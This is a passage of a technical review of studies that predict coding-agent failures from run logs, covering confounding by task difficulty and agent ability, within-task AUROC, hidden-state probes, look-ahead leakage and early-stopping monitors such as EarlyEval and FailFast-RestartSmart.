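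In Approach A, Mehtiyev and Assunção take one agent at a time and compare the lengths of its failed and successful runs across all tasks. They use the Mann-Whitney U test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in the other. Their effect size is Cliff's delta, the share of pairs of one failed and one successful run in which the failed run is longer, minus the share in which it is shorter. It equals 2 × AUROC − 1.

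Failed runs were longer for all 19 agents, by 14.0% to 111.9% (p < 0.001 for each). Cliff's delta ranged from 0.17 to 0.57, so a developer who used length alone to predict one agent's failures would get an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.78.

This approach leaves task difficulty as a confounder. An agent's failures are mostly on hard tasks, and hard tasks take longer even when the agent succeeds. Every agent took more steps on tasks that fewer agents solved. The rank correlation between run length and the share of agents that solved the task ranged from −0.13 to −0.57 across agents.

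Approach B compares runs on the same task. For each task that some agents solved and others failed, Mehtiyev and Assunção subtract the average length of the successful runs from that of the failed runs. They then apply the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks these differences by absolute size and checks whether they tend to fall on one side of zero. On the 416 tasks with both outcomes, successful runs averaged 44.0 steps and failed runs 39.6, about 10% fewer. Successful runs were longer on 263 of these tasks (63%), and the test gave a p-value of 1.9 × 10<sup>−9</sup>.

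Approach B leaves the agent as a confounder. When 19 agents attempt the same task, the successful runs come mostly from the stronger agents, which may simply work for longer. An invented example with two agents and two tasks reproduces both results:

| Agent and task | Steps in every run | Solved, out of 100 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Careful agent, easy task | 40 | 90 |
| Careful agent, hard task | 60 | 50 |
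| Hasty agent, easy task | 20 | 50 |
| Hasty agent, hard task | 40 | 10 |

Every run by a given agent on a given task has the same length, so length can't be used to distinguish that agent's failures on the task from its successes. Yet under Approach A, each agent's failed runs are longer on average than its successful ones, at 57 steps versus 47 for the careful agent and 33 versus 23 for the hasty agent. Under Approach B, failed runs are shorter on average than successful ones within each task. On the easy task, they average 23 steps versus 33, because the hasty agent produced most of the failures. On the hard task, they average 47 versus 57.

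Agents also differ in their scaffolds, not only in ability. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a study of coding agents' source code, notes that a run may be short because the scaffold searches efficiently, ends runs early or has a low step limit. It adds that Majgaonkar and colleagues compared scaffolds running different language models, so their comparison can't show whether the scaffold or the model caused a difference in behaviour.

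The tiny p-value for Approach B also needs some care, because the test treats the 416 tasks as independent even though the same 19 agents supplied the runs for all of them. The result is solid for these agents, but another 19 might give a different result. The test also counts each task equally, however lopsided its outcomes. If 18 agents solve a task and one fails, it compares a single failed run, probably from a weak agent, with the average of 18 successful ones.

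### Tasks that everyone solves or nobody solves

Of the 500 tasks, 55 were solved by no agent and 29 by every agent. Approach B excludes these 84 tasks because each lacks one of the two averages it compares. Approach A includes them, with the 55 contributing only failures and the 29 only successes. The two approaches therefore differ in the tasks they cover as well as in what they hold fixed.

Which tasks drop out of the comparison depends on which agents attempt them. *What 48,000 AI Agent Trajectories Reveal* (Thakur, 2026), a researcher's self-published post about 134 systems on the same benchmark, reports only 32 tasks that none of them solved. A larger or stronger set of agents brings some tasks into the comparison and may remove others.

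Mehtiyev and Assunção had to use other methods for the 55 unsolved tasks. Twelve of these need at most ten changed lines in one file, and human annotators had judged that each would take less than an hour. They compared these twelve with 25 similarly small tasks that every agent solved. Five of 90 task features differed at the 5% level, about as many as chance alone would produce. The strongest difference, in the number of failing tests that a fix must repair, had a p-value below 0.001 and is harder to attribute to chance.

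Mehtiyev and Assunção also read the logs of the best agents on the twelve tasks. The agents found the right file every time and edited it in ten cases, but in ten cases they misjudged where or how broadly to intervene. For example, a bug in the plotting library matplotlib doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent changed four files of display code, whereas the official fix changes three lines in the code that saves the figure. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute such misjudgements to a gap in architectural reasoning. This explanation is plausible, but they had no successful runs on these tasks for comparison, and tests that require more than the bug report mentions could produce the same pattern.

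### Fixing both the agent and the task

A comparison can remove both confounders if one agent attempts each task several times. Together AI's *CoderForge-Preview* (2026) contains 258,134 such runs, released for training coding agents. The company had one model, Qwen3-Coder-480B, attempt each task four or eight times in the OpenHands scaffold, with a limit of 100 steps per run. On tasks from the SWE-Rebench set, successful runs averaged 56.2 steps and failed runs averaged 72.0. This is an Approach A comparison, with one agent and many tasks, and it shows the usual result that failed runs are longer.

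Researchers who analysed the collection in a post on their own website also compared runs on the same task. They give its size as 413,278 runs, but that figure counts the 155,144 successful runs twice. In the SWE-Rebench part, when they paired failed and successful runs at random, the failed run had more bash commands (instructions to the operating system) in 70% of the pairs. When both runs attempted the same task, the figure was 53%, and chance would give 50%. Bash commands are only part of a run's length, and nobody has reviewed the post, but this drop is what one would expect if task difficulty produced most of the association between longer runs and failure. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also fix both agent and task, for a wider range of agents.

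The remaining association may arise because failure makes runs longer. For the preprint *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026), human annotators used drafts by a language model to locate the decisive mistake in 1,184 failed runs on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. In half of these runs, the mistake had occurred by step 7, although the median failed run lasted 27 steps. In 82% of the runs, the agent continued past the point from which it never recovered. The most wasteful runs, in which the agent kept repairing the wrong problem, continued for a median of 21 more steps. These extra steps did not cause the failure, and an alarm triggered by run length would go off well after the mistake.

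### What the better agents do

Since length gave contradictory answers, Mehtiyev and Assunção looked at how agents spend their steps. For each of the 19 agents, they compared three habits with the share of tasks it solved:

| Habit | Rank correlation with success rate |
|---|---|
| Making the first edit later, after gathering context | +0.68 (p < 0.001) |
| Spending more of the first ten steps on editing | −0.78 (p < 0.001) |
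| Spending more of the whole run on validation, such as running tests | +0.50 (p < 0.05) |

The share of steps spent on validation ranged from 39.3% for Claude Opus 4.5 in Sonar's scaffold to 0.1% for Doubao in the Trae scaffold. Yet Doubao solved 78.5% of the tasks, almost as many as the leader. Mehtiyev and Assunção infer that a strong enough model can write correct code without testing it. Their text-matching rules may instead have missed the way Trae runs tests, and they acknowledge that differences between the scaffolds' tools may affect the results.

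These correlations are calculated across 19 agents, not 9,374 runs. Even if the agents were independent, a 95% interval for the validation result would run from roughly 0.05 to 0.8. They are not independent, because six use SWE-agent and another six OpenHands. More importantly, the correlations describe how good agents differ from weak ones, not whether a particular agent is more likely to fail in the runs where it edits early.

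Mehtiyev and Assunção nevertheless suggest that a monitor could watch the first ten steps and flag runs in which the agent edits too soon. Their own results make this doubtful, because Claude 3 Opus edited immediately on both simple and complex tasks, while Claude 4 Sonnet in OpenHands waited until about step 9.5 on both. The monitor would flag nearly every Claude 3 Opus run and hardly any Claude 4 Sonnet runs. That would only identify the weaker agent, and the developer already knew which one was weaker.

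The post on the CoderForge runs checks the same habits within one agent. It tested more than 30 behaviours, measured over the first 30% of each run, by comparing failed and successful runs of the same task. Six behaviours passed the threshold of pointing to the right run in more than 55% of the pairs where the two runs differed on that behaviour. The run that devoted less than 40% of its early bash commands to tests was the failed one in 56.3% of 12,286 pairs, a small effect that agrees with the validation result. The run that searched before its first edit was the successful one in only 47.5% of pairs. A habit that separates strong agents from weak ones may therefore not predict which of an agent's runs will succeed.

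The larger effects in the post may partly reflect run length. Editing three or more files early pointed to the failed run in 63.7% of 2,428 pairs, and repeating an identical command did so in 59.6% of 6,510. But both behaviours were measured over the first 30% of each run, which is 30 steps of a 100-step run and only 15 of a 50-step run, so longer runs had more chances to show them. The instructions also limit what the data can show about good habits. Together AI told the agent in every run to run the tests and explore the code before fixing anything, and even among the failed SWE-Rebench runs, 86.3% included a test before the first edit.

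### Signals that change between systems

Thakur started with 48,580 runs by 134 systems and more than 40 features, looking for a few warning signs that work for any coding agent. Most features did not carry over between scaffolds. In SWE-agent, failed runs more often contained errors that increased over the run, repeated visits to the same files, and hedging words such as "maybe". In OpenHands, the same signals were inconsistent or close to zero. Thakur attributes this to models in SWE-agent writing out their reasoning at every step, whereas OpenHands relies more on structured tool calls and leaves less text to measure. If so, a low count of hedging words means different things in the two scaffolds.

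The most consistent signal was vocabulary richness, the number of different words in the agent's reasoning divided by the total number of words. Among 2,904 SWE-agent runs, the quarter with the richest vocabulary succeeded 60.2% of the time, compared with 10.7% for the poorest quarter. Longer texts repeat more words, so this ratio also partly measures length. Adjusting for length reduced the difference between successful and failed runs from 0.89 to 0.59 standard deviations. Across seven combinations of model and scaffold, the unadjusted difference ranged from 0.22 for GPT-5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.5, both in OpenHands. None of these figures comes from comparing runs of the same task, which Thakur acknowledges would be a stronger design.

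Thakur also tested whether agents should search before they edit. The raw gaps looked like practical advice:

| Model in SWE-agent | Success when it searched first | Success when it edited first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 25% | 12% |
| Claude 3.5 | 40% | 28% |
| GPT-4o | 31% | 18% |

Among runs of the same model in the same band of task difficulty, the gap shrank to between 1 and 3 points and did not always favour searching. Thakur concludes that capable agents search first, but that searching does not cause their ability. But differences in ability between models cannot explain the gaps in the table, because each row compares runs of a single model. Most of each gap must come from task difficulty, since models tended to search first on easier tasks.

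### Separating a habit from ability

If a habit never varies across an agent's runs, no adjustment can separate the habit's effect from the agent's. Analysts could group the runs by agent and apply the Mantel-Haenszel formula, but only agents whose habits vary between runs would contribute to the estimate. Mehtiyev and Assunção found that agents' habits varied little with the complexity of the task.

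Adjusting for ability across agents creates a different problem, because the obvious measure of an agent's ability is its success rate. If reading the code first helps, it has already raised that rate, so adjusting for the rate would remove the effect along with the confounding. An outside measure, such as the model's score on programming questions that require no exploration, would be safer, but it would still not account for other differences between agents.

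Running the same model in two scaffolds comes closer to a fair comparison, because the model's ability stays fixed while its habits may change. Mehtiyev and Assunção compared SWE-agent, which has about 350 characters of instructions, with OpenHands, which has 5,602. Claude 4 Sonnet averaged 18.2 validation actions per run and solved 66.6% of the tasks in SWE-agent, compared with 20.0 actions and 70.4% in OpenHands. The number of validation actions barely changed, so its effect on success remains unknown. Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved much more, from 33.6% in SWE-agent to 53.0% in OpenHands, but the scaffolds differ in their tools as well as their instructions, and any of these differences could be responsible.

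Mehtiyev and Assunção conclude that the scaffold matters less as models improve, because the gap between two scaffolds fell from 19.4 percentage points with Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 3.8 with Claude 4 Sonnet and 0.9 with Claude Opus 4.5. But a third scaffold, from EPAM, solved 76.8% of tasks with Claude 4 Sonnet, and including it widens the gap for that model to 10.2 points. The gap still shrinks with each model, but this trend is based on only a handful of leaderboard entries.

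Differences in ability between models can also mislead a predictor that isn't told which model produced a run. In the preprint *Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026), seven models each attempted the SWE-bench Verified tasks once in the same scaffold. Shi and Assunção trained predictors on the text of the logs, without the models' names, and tested them on pairs of runs in which one model failed a task and another solved it. The predictors gave the failed run a higher failure score in about 60% of pairs. A score based only on each model's overall failure rate did so in 72%.

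Shi and Assunção divided the pairs by which model had failed to find out what the predictors had learned. The predictors were right in 68% to 69% of pairs when the weaker model had failed, but in only 42% when the stronger one had. A predictor that recognised a run going wrong should beat 50% in both cases. These predictors had mostly learned to recognise the weaker models from how they work. They then used conditional logistic regression to test whether the predictors' scores improved prediction beyond knowing which model produced the run, and found no measurable gain.

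The seven models were fairly close in ability, and model identity explained only 2.5% of the variation in outcomes. With 23 models, it explained about 10%. A similar calculation from the success rates of Mehtiyev and Assunção's 19 agents gives about 18%, so ability could confound their comparisons even more. In all these leaderboard data, each agent attempts each task only once, so we cannot tell whether an agent that failed lacked the ability to solve the task or would have succeeded on a second attempt.

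## Repeated attempts at one task: what failure predictors detect

When one agent attempts the same task several times, differences in the task or the agent cannot explain why some attempts fail and others succeed. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues used repeated attempts to examine predictors that score a run while it is in progress. Developers hope to use such predictors to stop bad runs early, and their reported AUROC is often between 0.85 and 0.94. The researchers concluded that much of this performance comes from distinguishing hard tasks from easy ones. Early in a run, the predictors were barely able to distinguish which attempts at a given task would fail.

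A developer who knows that a task is hard can better decide whether to attempt it, and with which model. But to justify stopping a run already under way, the developer needs evidence that this attempt is going worse than another would. Nearly all the results below concern task failure, and one concerns unsafe behaviour.

### The pairs behind an AUROC

In the earlier Django example, the agent failed one attempt in ten on the easier task and nine in ten on the harder one. A predictor that used only these failure rates scored 0.90 over all 20 runs. This score comes from comparing each failed run with each successful run, which gives 100 pairs because there are 10 of each.

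| Failed run and successful run | Pairs | Predictor's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Failure on the harder task, success on the easier | 81 | Right |
| Failure on the easier task, success on the harder | 1 | Wrong |
| Both runs from the same task | 18 | Tie, counts half |

The AUROC is (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90. The 9 comes from ties, which is what guessing would earn.

Every AUROC is an average over such pairs, so it can be split into the average over same-task pairs and the average over all other pairs, each weighted by its share:

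$$A_{pool} = w\,A_{within} + (1-w)\,A_{cross}$$

Here *w* is the share of pairs in which both runs attempt the same task. A task *u* with *P*<sub>u</sub> failed and *N*<sub>u</sub> successful runs supplies *P*<sub>u</sub>*N*<sub>u</sub> same-task pairs, so

$$w = \frac{\sum_u P_u N_u}{\left(\sum_u P_u\right)\left(\sum_u N_u\right)}$$

For the two Django tasks, *w* is 0.18, the within-task AUROC *A*<sub>within</sub> is 0.5 and *A*<sub>cross</sub> is 81/82, which again gives 0.90. If a collection includes several models, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues count a pair as same-task only when the same model produced both runs.

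A benchmark has hundreds of tasks instead of two, so *w* is tiny. If *K* tasks each have *P* failed and *N* successful runs, then *w* = *KPN*/(*KP* × *KN*) = 1/*K*, or 0.2% for 500 tasks. Tasks that the agent always solves or always fails reduce *w* further, because their runs increase only the denominator. The highest *w* that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues report for their main collections is 0.068%. Improving a predictor from chance to perfect ranking on same-task pairs would then raise its pooled AUROC by only 0.0003.

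| Collection | Models | Runs | Tasks | Mixed outcomes | *w* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | Three Llama-3 models | 80,036 | 3,591 | 22.0% | 0.025% |
| SWE-rebench | Qwen3-Coder-480B | 67,074 | 6,306 | 27.6% | 0.0034% |
| LiveClawBench | 17 models | 6,834 | 134 | 21.9% | 0.0088% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Laguna-XS.2 | 5,000 | 500 | 40.6% | 0.068% |
| Latent Programming Horizons | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 5,000 | 500 | 34.8% | – |

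"Mixed outcomes" is the share of model-task combinations with at least one failure and one success. The within-task AUROC compares failures with successes on the same task, so it uses only these combinations, which are a minority of the data. The share also depends on the number of attempts. A task that an agent solves 90% of the time has a 27% chance of showing both outcomes in three attempts and a 65% chance in ten. All the collections consist of coding tasks except LiveClawBench, which covers ten domains.

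### Predicting failure without the run

A predictor that uses nothing from the current run can still reach a high pooled AUROC. The "difficulty oracle" scores each run by how often the same model failed the same task. Its pooled AUROC is 0.945 on the SWE-agent runs and 0.974 on SWE-rebench. Its AUROC within a task is exactly 0.5, because every attempt at the task gets the same score.

For the pooled figure, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues leave out the current run when they calculate its task's failure rate, so that the run's outcome doesn't affect its own score. They do not do this for the within-task figure, because it would automatically rank failed runs below successful ones. For example, if one of ten attempts failed, the failed run would score 0/9 and each successful run 1/9.

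The oracle needs earlier attempts at the task, which a developer may not have. Predictors that use only the bug report and the project name do much worse, with a pooled AUROC of 0.598 on SWE-agent and 0.616 on SWE-rebench. Better descriptions of the task help. On LiveClawBench, a predictor that uses the difficulty level and domain assigned by the benchmark's creators has an AUROC of 0.826. One that uses only which of the 17 models is running has an AUROC of 0.568, so differences between tasks matter far more there than differences between models.

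A check on τ²-bench, in which agents serve simulated customers, suggests that the problem also occurs outside coding. Across 18 combinations of domain, model and configuration, the oracle had a median pooled AUROC of 0.855. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also report a median of 0.954, but that version includes the current run's outcome in the failure rate, which makes a large difference with about four attempts per task. Even with ten attempts per task, leaving out the current run would lower the Django figure from 0.90 to 0.81.

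### What the first steps add

To measure what a run itself reveals, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues trained predictors on its first few steps. The predictors used the lengths of messages, error words, repetition, the variety of tools and the text of the log. No task appeared in both the training and the test data. The results for SWE-agent were:

| Steps observed | Pooled AUROC | Within-task AUROC | Runs that got this far |
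|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.644 | 0.517 | 79,929 |
| 5 | 0.686 | 0.543 | 77,951 |
| 10 | 0.722 | 0.599 | 63,657 |
| 20 | 0.746 | 0.653 | 35,554 |

On SWE-rebench, the within-task AUROC stayed between 0.494 and 0.501 from 2 to 20 steps, while the pooled AUROC was 0.66 to 0.67. A developer who saw only the pooled figures would think the predictor worked on both collections.

On LiveClawBench, the outcomes of earlier attempts alone gave a pooled AUROC of 0.894, and the complete log of a run alone gave 0.726. Combining them gave 0.923, so even the complete log added only 0.029 once the earlier outcomes were known. Within a task, the features of the complete log reached an AUROC of 0.587.

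A permutation test checks whether a within-task AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than chance would explain. Suppose 3 of 10 attempts at a task failed. The test keeps the predictor's scores as they are and randomly picks which 3 attempts to count as failures. It does this for every task, recalculates the within-task AUROC, and repeats the process many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give an AUROC at least as far from 0.5 as the real one. Shuffling outcomes across tasks would be a mistake, because a predictor that only recognised hard tasks would then look significant.

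A formula in the preprint gives the spread of the shuffled results:

$$\sigma = \frac{1}{M}\sqrt{\frac{1}{12}\sum_u M_u\,(n_u + 1)}$$

Here *M*<sub>u</sub> is the number of same-task pairs from task *u*, *n*<sub>u</sub> is the number of runs of task *u*, and *M* is the total number of same-task pairs.

The 500 mixed combinations in LiveClawBench supply 1,000 same-task pairs, which is consistent with three attempts per combination. With three attempts each, chance scores would have a standard deviation of about 0.018, so results between 0.46 and 0.54 are unremarkable. The early predictors scored 0.498 to 0.542 on these pairs. One result after five steps had a p-value of 0.027, but it was not significant after correction for multiple testing.

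Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues write that none of their permutation tests survived this correction. That is hard to reconcile with the SWE-agent results, which they elsewhere describe as above chance. SWE-agent has 220,055 same-task pairs, so the spread should be well below 0.02, and a value of 0.543 after five steps is unlikely to be due to chance. The SWE-agent signal is better described as real but weak.

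### Looking inside the model

A model's internal computations might indicate that a run is going badly even when its actions don't. To test this, Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues fed the recorded runs from Latent Programming Horizons back into the two models that had produced them. They stopped each run after 1, 3, 5 or 10 steps and read the hidden state, the list of 2,048 numbers that the model computes at a given layer. They then used a probe, here a logistic regression on those numbers, to predict whether the run would fail.

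The average within-task AUROC was 0.509 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 0.513 for Laguna-XS.2. Only one combination of layer and step was significant after correction, with an AUROC of 0.551 on the Qwen model. The probes identified the project almost perfectly and recovered a planted signal, so they could find information that was present. For Laguna-XS.2, a baseline that used only the length of the run so far had a higher pooled AUROC than the best probe at every checkpoint. But the baseline's within-task AUROC was 0.502 to 0.503, so the length effects that changed direction in the previous section nearly disappear here once both agent and task are fixed.

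Hidden states may still contain a weak early warning of failure. With 142 mixed tasks for Laguna-XS.2, the study could rule out a within-task AUROC of about 0.554 or higher, but not one of 0.53.

In the preprint *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) found a similar gap for models that solve reasoning problems. Bulut took 192,315 solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and scored each by whether other attempts at the same problem were correct. This gave an AUROC of 0.873, although 92% of the problems had only one other attempt to use. Published probes of hidden states have AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.95 for predicting whether an answer will be correct. Some of these figures come from studies with one attempt per problem, where *w* is zero and the AUROC includes no comparisons between attempts at the same problem.

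Bulut then reconstructed one of the published probes using 128 maths problems, with 256 attempts at each. The probe reads the hidden state after the model has written only four tokens (word fragments). Its pooled AUROC was 0.849, close to the published 0.84. On the 22 problems with enough successes and failures, its within-problem AUROC was 0.496 (95% interval 0.466 to 0.527), no better than chance. By the sixteenth token, the pooled AUROC was also indistinguishable from chance. Bulut attributes these results to the probe picking up traces of the question, which fade as the model writes.

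Some early signal remained. A probe trained on how each attempt differed from the average for its problem reached an AUROC of 0.556 after 32 tokens. When each problem was analysed separately, three of the 22 had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. In two of these, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning. But the three problems accounted for only 84 of 2,178 failures, so they barely affect an average over all failures. Coding agents could have similar exceptions even if their average is near 0.5.

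### Automata and look-ahead leakage

Predictors built by other researchers might find signals that the study's own predictors missed. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest figures, with an AUROC of 0.941 on the telecom part of τ²-bench and 0.799 on SWE-agent. Its method replaces each message in a log with a label such as "search" or "edit" and counts how often each label follows another. This produces an automaton, a map with one state per label and arrows for the transitions between states.

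The method uses these counts to measure how unusual each step of a new run is. Suppose there are ten labels, and "edit" followed "search" in 30 of 100 past cases. The method adds one to every count, so it estimates the probability of that step as 31/110 = 0.28. The step's surprise is −log₂ 0.28, or 1.8 bits, and is higher for rarer steps. A classifier then predicts failure from the surprise scores and from features of each state, such as how often the run visits it and how often errors occur there. On ATBench, where the classifier predicts unsafe behaviour instead of task failure, its AUROC was 0.894.

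Cho and colleagues did not publish their software, so Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues rebuilt the method from its description. On complete SWE-agent runs, the rebuilt version reached 0.806, close to the original 0.799. After one step, it reached 0.565 with all tasks pooled and 0.507 within tasks.

They also found a flaw in how Cho and colleagues tested early prediction. The test gives the predictor information from the future, which is called look-ahead leakage. The original study sets its checkpoints at a fraction of the finished run, such as the first 25%, so the predictor gets 5 steps of a 20-step run and 25 steps of a 100-step run. Anything that reflects the number of steps in the excerpt therefore also reveals the run's final length, which is related to failure. A predictor in live use would not have this information, because nobody knows when an unfinished run is 25% complete.

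The leak made a large difference. The rebuilt predictor scored 0.630 at the 25% checkpoint, but 0.566 at a fixed checkpoint with a similar number of steps. Final length alone scored 0.614. Checkpoints set at a fixed number of steps or tokens avoid this leak, although runs that end before a late checkpoint still drop out of the comparison.

Cho and colleagues also describe a live monitor for SWE-agent runs that raises its alarm, on average, 32% of the way through. Its F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of failures caught, is 0.904. Cho and colleagues acknowledge that raising an alarm on every run would score slightly higher, at 0.914, because 84.3% of these runs fail.

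### EarlyEval and the purpose of a prediction

In *EarlyEval*, Shi, Sun and colleagues (2026) try to make benchmarks cheaper to run, and recognising hard tasks helps with that. Their system checks a run after every step. One classifier estimates the chance of success and another the chance of failure. When either estimate is high enough, the system stops the run and records the predicted result. The classifiers are trained on other agents' attempts at the same benchmark tasks. Where the benchmark publishes correct solutions, the system also compares the agent's work with them.

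On SWE-bench Verified, EarlyEval stopped about 35% of runs early and correctly predicted the outcomes of about 95% of those. This saved 26% of all steps and changed each agent's measured success rate by 1.1 percentage points on average. The ranking of the 16 agents hardly changed. On two other benchmarks, EarlyEval saved 13% to 25% of steps, with an accuracy of 89% to 97%. A developer who only wants to estimate an agent's score in fewer steps does not need to know whether the predictions were based on the task or the run.

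A developer who wants to stop failing runs in daily use needs to know which attempts at a task will fail. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues tested the released EarlyEval software on SWE-rebench. Their test was harder than the original because it used new tasks, so the classifiers had no earlier attempts at those tasks to learn from. Before the agent had done anything, EarlyEval reached a pooled AUROC of up to 0.72. The within-task AUROC was 0.49 to 0.52 after one step and 0.45 to 0.52 through five steps. Even at the end of the run it was below 0.58, compared with 0.77 pooled. These results suggest that the savings Shi and colleagues report would not carry over to deciding which attempt to abandon, though they do not contradict those savings.

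### Later steps and weaker models

The within-task signal grows as a run goes on, as the SWE-agent table shows. But many runs end before step 20, so the table's rows describe different sets of runs. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis on the 63,657 runs that lasted at least ten steps. The within-task AUROC rose from 0.509 after one step to 0.598 after ten, so the growth does not come from short runs dropping out. A predictor trained directly on same-task pairs did slightly better early on, but its AUROC was still only 0.547 after five steps.

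The signal is also weaker for stronger models. Across the 17 models on LiveClawBench, the rank correlation between a model's capability and the within-task AUROC of its runs was −0.66 (p = 0.004). The AUROC was 0.832 for the weakest model, and 0.444 and 0.490 for the two strongest. On SWE-agent, the AUROC after ten steps fell from 0.636 for the smallest Llama model to 0.569 for the largest.

The figures for each of the 17 models are imprecise. If the 500 mixed combinations were spread evenly, each model would have about 29, and chance alone would move its AUROC by about 0.075. The weakest model's 0.832 is much further than that from 0.5, the value for no signal, but 0.444 is compatible with no signal. The models also differ in more than capability. A plausible explanation for the trend is that weak agents fail visibly, with errors and repeated edits, while strong agents find the right file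 and make a change that looks reasonable but is wrong. If so, monitors will look better when tested on older models than on current ones.

### How accurate a monitor must be

Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues replayed recorded runs under a fixed token budget to test whether such predictions are worth acting on. At each turn, a policy chooses a task, and the simulation draws one of that task's recorded attempts at random and subtracts the tokens it used from the budget. If the attempt succeeded, the task is removed from the pool as solved. The aim is to solve as many tasks as possible before the budget runs out.

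Choosing tasks well greatly increased the number solved. With Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and a budget of two million tokens, taking the 500 tasks in rotation solved 53.0 on average. Ranking them by the other model's success rate, divided by the average number of tokens per attempt, solved 166.6. A policy that started from the same information and updated its estimates as results came in solved 162.0. Using the model's own true success rates would have solved 172.9. These comparisons somewhat overstate the benefit of ranking, because every ranking uses average token counts from the complete recordings, which a developer would not have at the start. The ranking also works well because the same tasks are hard for both models, whose success rates on individual tasks have a correlation of 0.86.

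Stopping runs early did not help. The researchers used the rebuilt automaton to score Laguna-XS.2's runs after five steps, set the alarm threshold on 250 tasks and tested it on the other 250. For a stopped run, the simulation counted only the tokens already used. Adding the monitor to the policy that updates its estimates reduced the number of solved tasks by 0.6 to 4.2, depending on the budget, but every 95% interval included zero. The monitor without task selection led to 17 to 49 fewer solved tasks than task selection without the monitor, and no more than simple rotation.

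The study then replaced the monitor with artificial ones set to chosen levels of within-task AUROC. With a budget of ten million tokens, stopping runs became worthwhile at a within-task AUROC of about 0.84. With five million, the threshold was about 0.93. If the monitor made most of its mistakes on hard tasks, the required AUROC rose to between 0.90 and 1.00. The study's early monitors reached 0.50 to 0.55.

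A likely reason for such high thresholds is that a good choice of tasks leaves few failures to stop. With a small budget, the policy chooses tasks that the agent nearly always solves, so most alarms would interrupt a success. Larger budgets also cover harder tasks, where more runs fail. This fits both the lower threshold at ten million tokens and the result on SWE-rebench, where even a perfect monitor did not help at budgets of two to ten million tokens and began to help only at 25 million.

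The thresholds therefore apply only to this setting, where the developer can move on to an easier task. A company whose customers each bring one problem can't do that. It may still want to stop a hopeless run to save money, and could accept a less accurate monitor if failed runs are expensive. The replay also discards all the work in a stopped run, although some of it may be useful.

### FailFast-RestartSmart

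Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, report that early stopping works for coding agents. Their monitor, FailFast, is a small language model that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. They trained it on 11 attempts at each of 350 SWE-bench Verified tasks and tested it on five attempts at each of 100 others. Part of the training compares failed and successful attempts at the same task at a similar stage, so that the monitor learns to detect more than the task's difficulty. It also learns to estimate how many of the bug's tests the agent's code would already pass. It raises no alarm during the first 20 steps of an attempt, which can last up to 100 steps, so it operates at the later stage where Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also found more signal.

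FailFast saved between 14.6% and 20.4% of tokens across four models, with an alarm threshold meant to stop 5% of the runs that would have succeeded. It saved the most on Qwen3.6-27B, where a rule based only on the number of steps saved 11.4%. The percentages for this model imply that FailFast stopped 67 of the 500 test runs, of which 51 would have failed and 16 would have succeeded. Stopping those 16 would lower the success rate from 66.6% to 63.4%.

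These results pool all 100 test tasks, so they do not show how well FailFast separates attempts at the same task. A test by Wang and colleagues suggests that much of the signal comes from the task itself. At a 15% false-alarm rate, the full monitor caught 58.1% of failing runs. It still caught 44.9% without the agent's recent steps, when it had mainly the bug report and the step count to go on.

*StopLoss* (2026) also reports savings from a small monitor trained on the outcomes of past runs. Its calculations include the cost of monitoring and of lost successes, and the monitor cost less overall than six policies in which a language model judges the run. *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer* (2026) regards FailFast-RestartSmart as evidence that better signals and interventions can work, but argues that researchers should evaluate a monitor together with what happens after it raises an alarm.

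What happens after the alarm made most of the difference for Wang and colleagues. RestartSmart starts a new attempt with the same model and offers it the code changes from the stopped run, which it can inspect, use or ignore. They compared this with a cold restart, which begins again from nothing. For Qwen3.6-27B, at a threshold meant to stop 25% of successful runs, the percentages imply these counts:

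| After the alarm | Failures rescued (of 114) | Successes lost (of 80) | Success rate | Extra tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | – | 66.6% | – |
| Cold restart | 23 | 22 | 66.8% | 18.2% |
| RestartSmart | 33 | 7 | 71.8% | 43.8% |

With the same alarms, a cold restart produced almost no gain, while RestartSmart produced a gain of 5.2 percentage points. Most of this difference came from successes that the new attempt preserved, since the earlier changes were often correct. The reported 95% interval for the 5.2-point gain, 2.8 to 7.6 points, is probably too narrow because it treats five attempts at each of 100 tasks as 500 independent runs.

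RestartSmart also costs more than letting every run finish, so early stopping in this form adds successes but does not save money. Wang and colleagues did not compare it with spending the same 43.8% on second attempts at tasks chosen for their difficulty, the approach that did best in the replay experiment.

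## Behaviours labelled by language models: the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

A program can count an agent's steps, but it cannot easily detect whether the agent checked its answer, because checking can mean looking at a second website, writing a small test or redoing a calculation. To find such behaviours in thousands of logs, researchers give a language model a written definition, have it label every run, and then compare the labels with the outcomes. The model labels some runs wrongly, which can weaken a real association or create a false one.

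*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) describes a project led from Princeton University that ran AI agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks, for about $40,000. A language model labelled 2,184 of these runs through Docent, a tool for searching agents' logs from the research organisation Transluce. The outcome was whether the agent succeeded or failed at its task.

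### Writing the rubrics

A rubric is a written procedure for deciding whether a run shows a behaviour. Kapoor and colleagues wrote rubrics for six behaviours: breaking an instruction, misusing a tool, recovering from an error, verifying a result, meeting an obstacle in the environment, and taking a shortcut. They began with a simple question for each benchmark and refined it in Docent, usually into a decision tree. GPT-5 then applied the final version to the runs.

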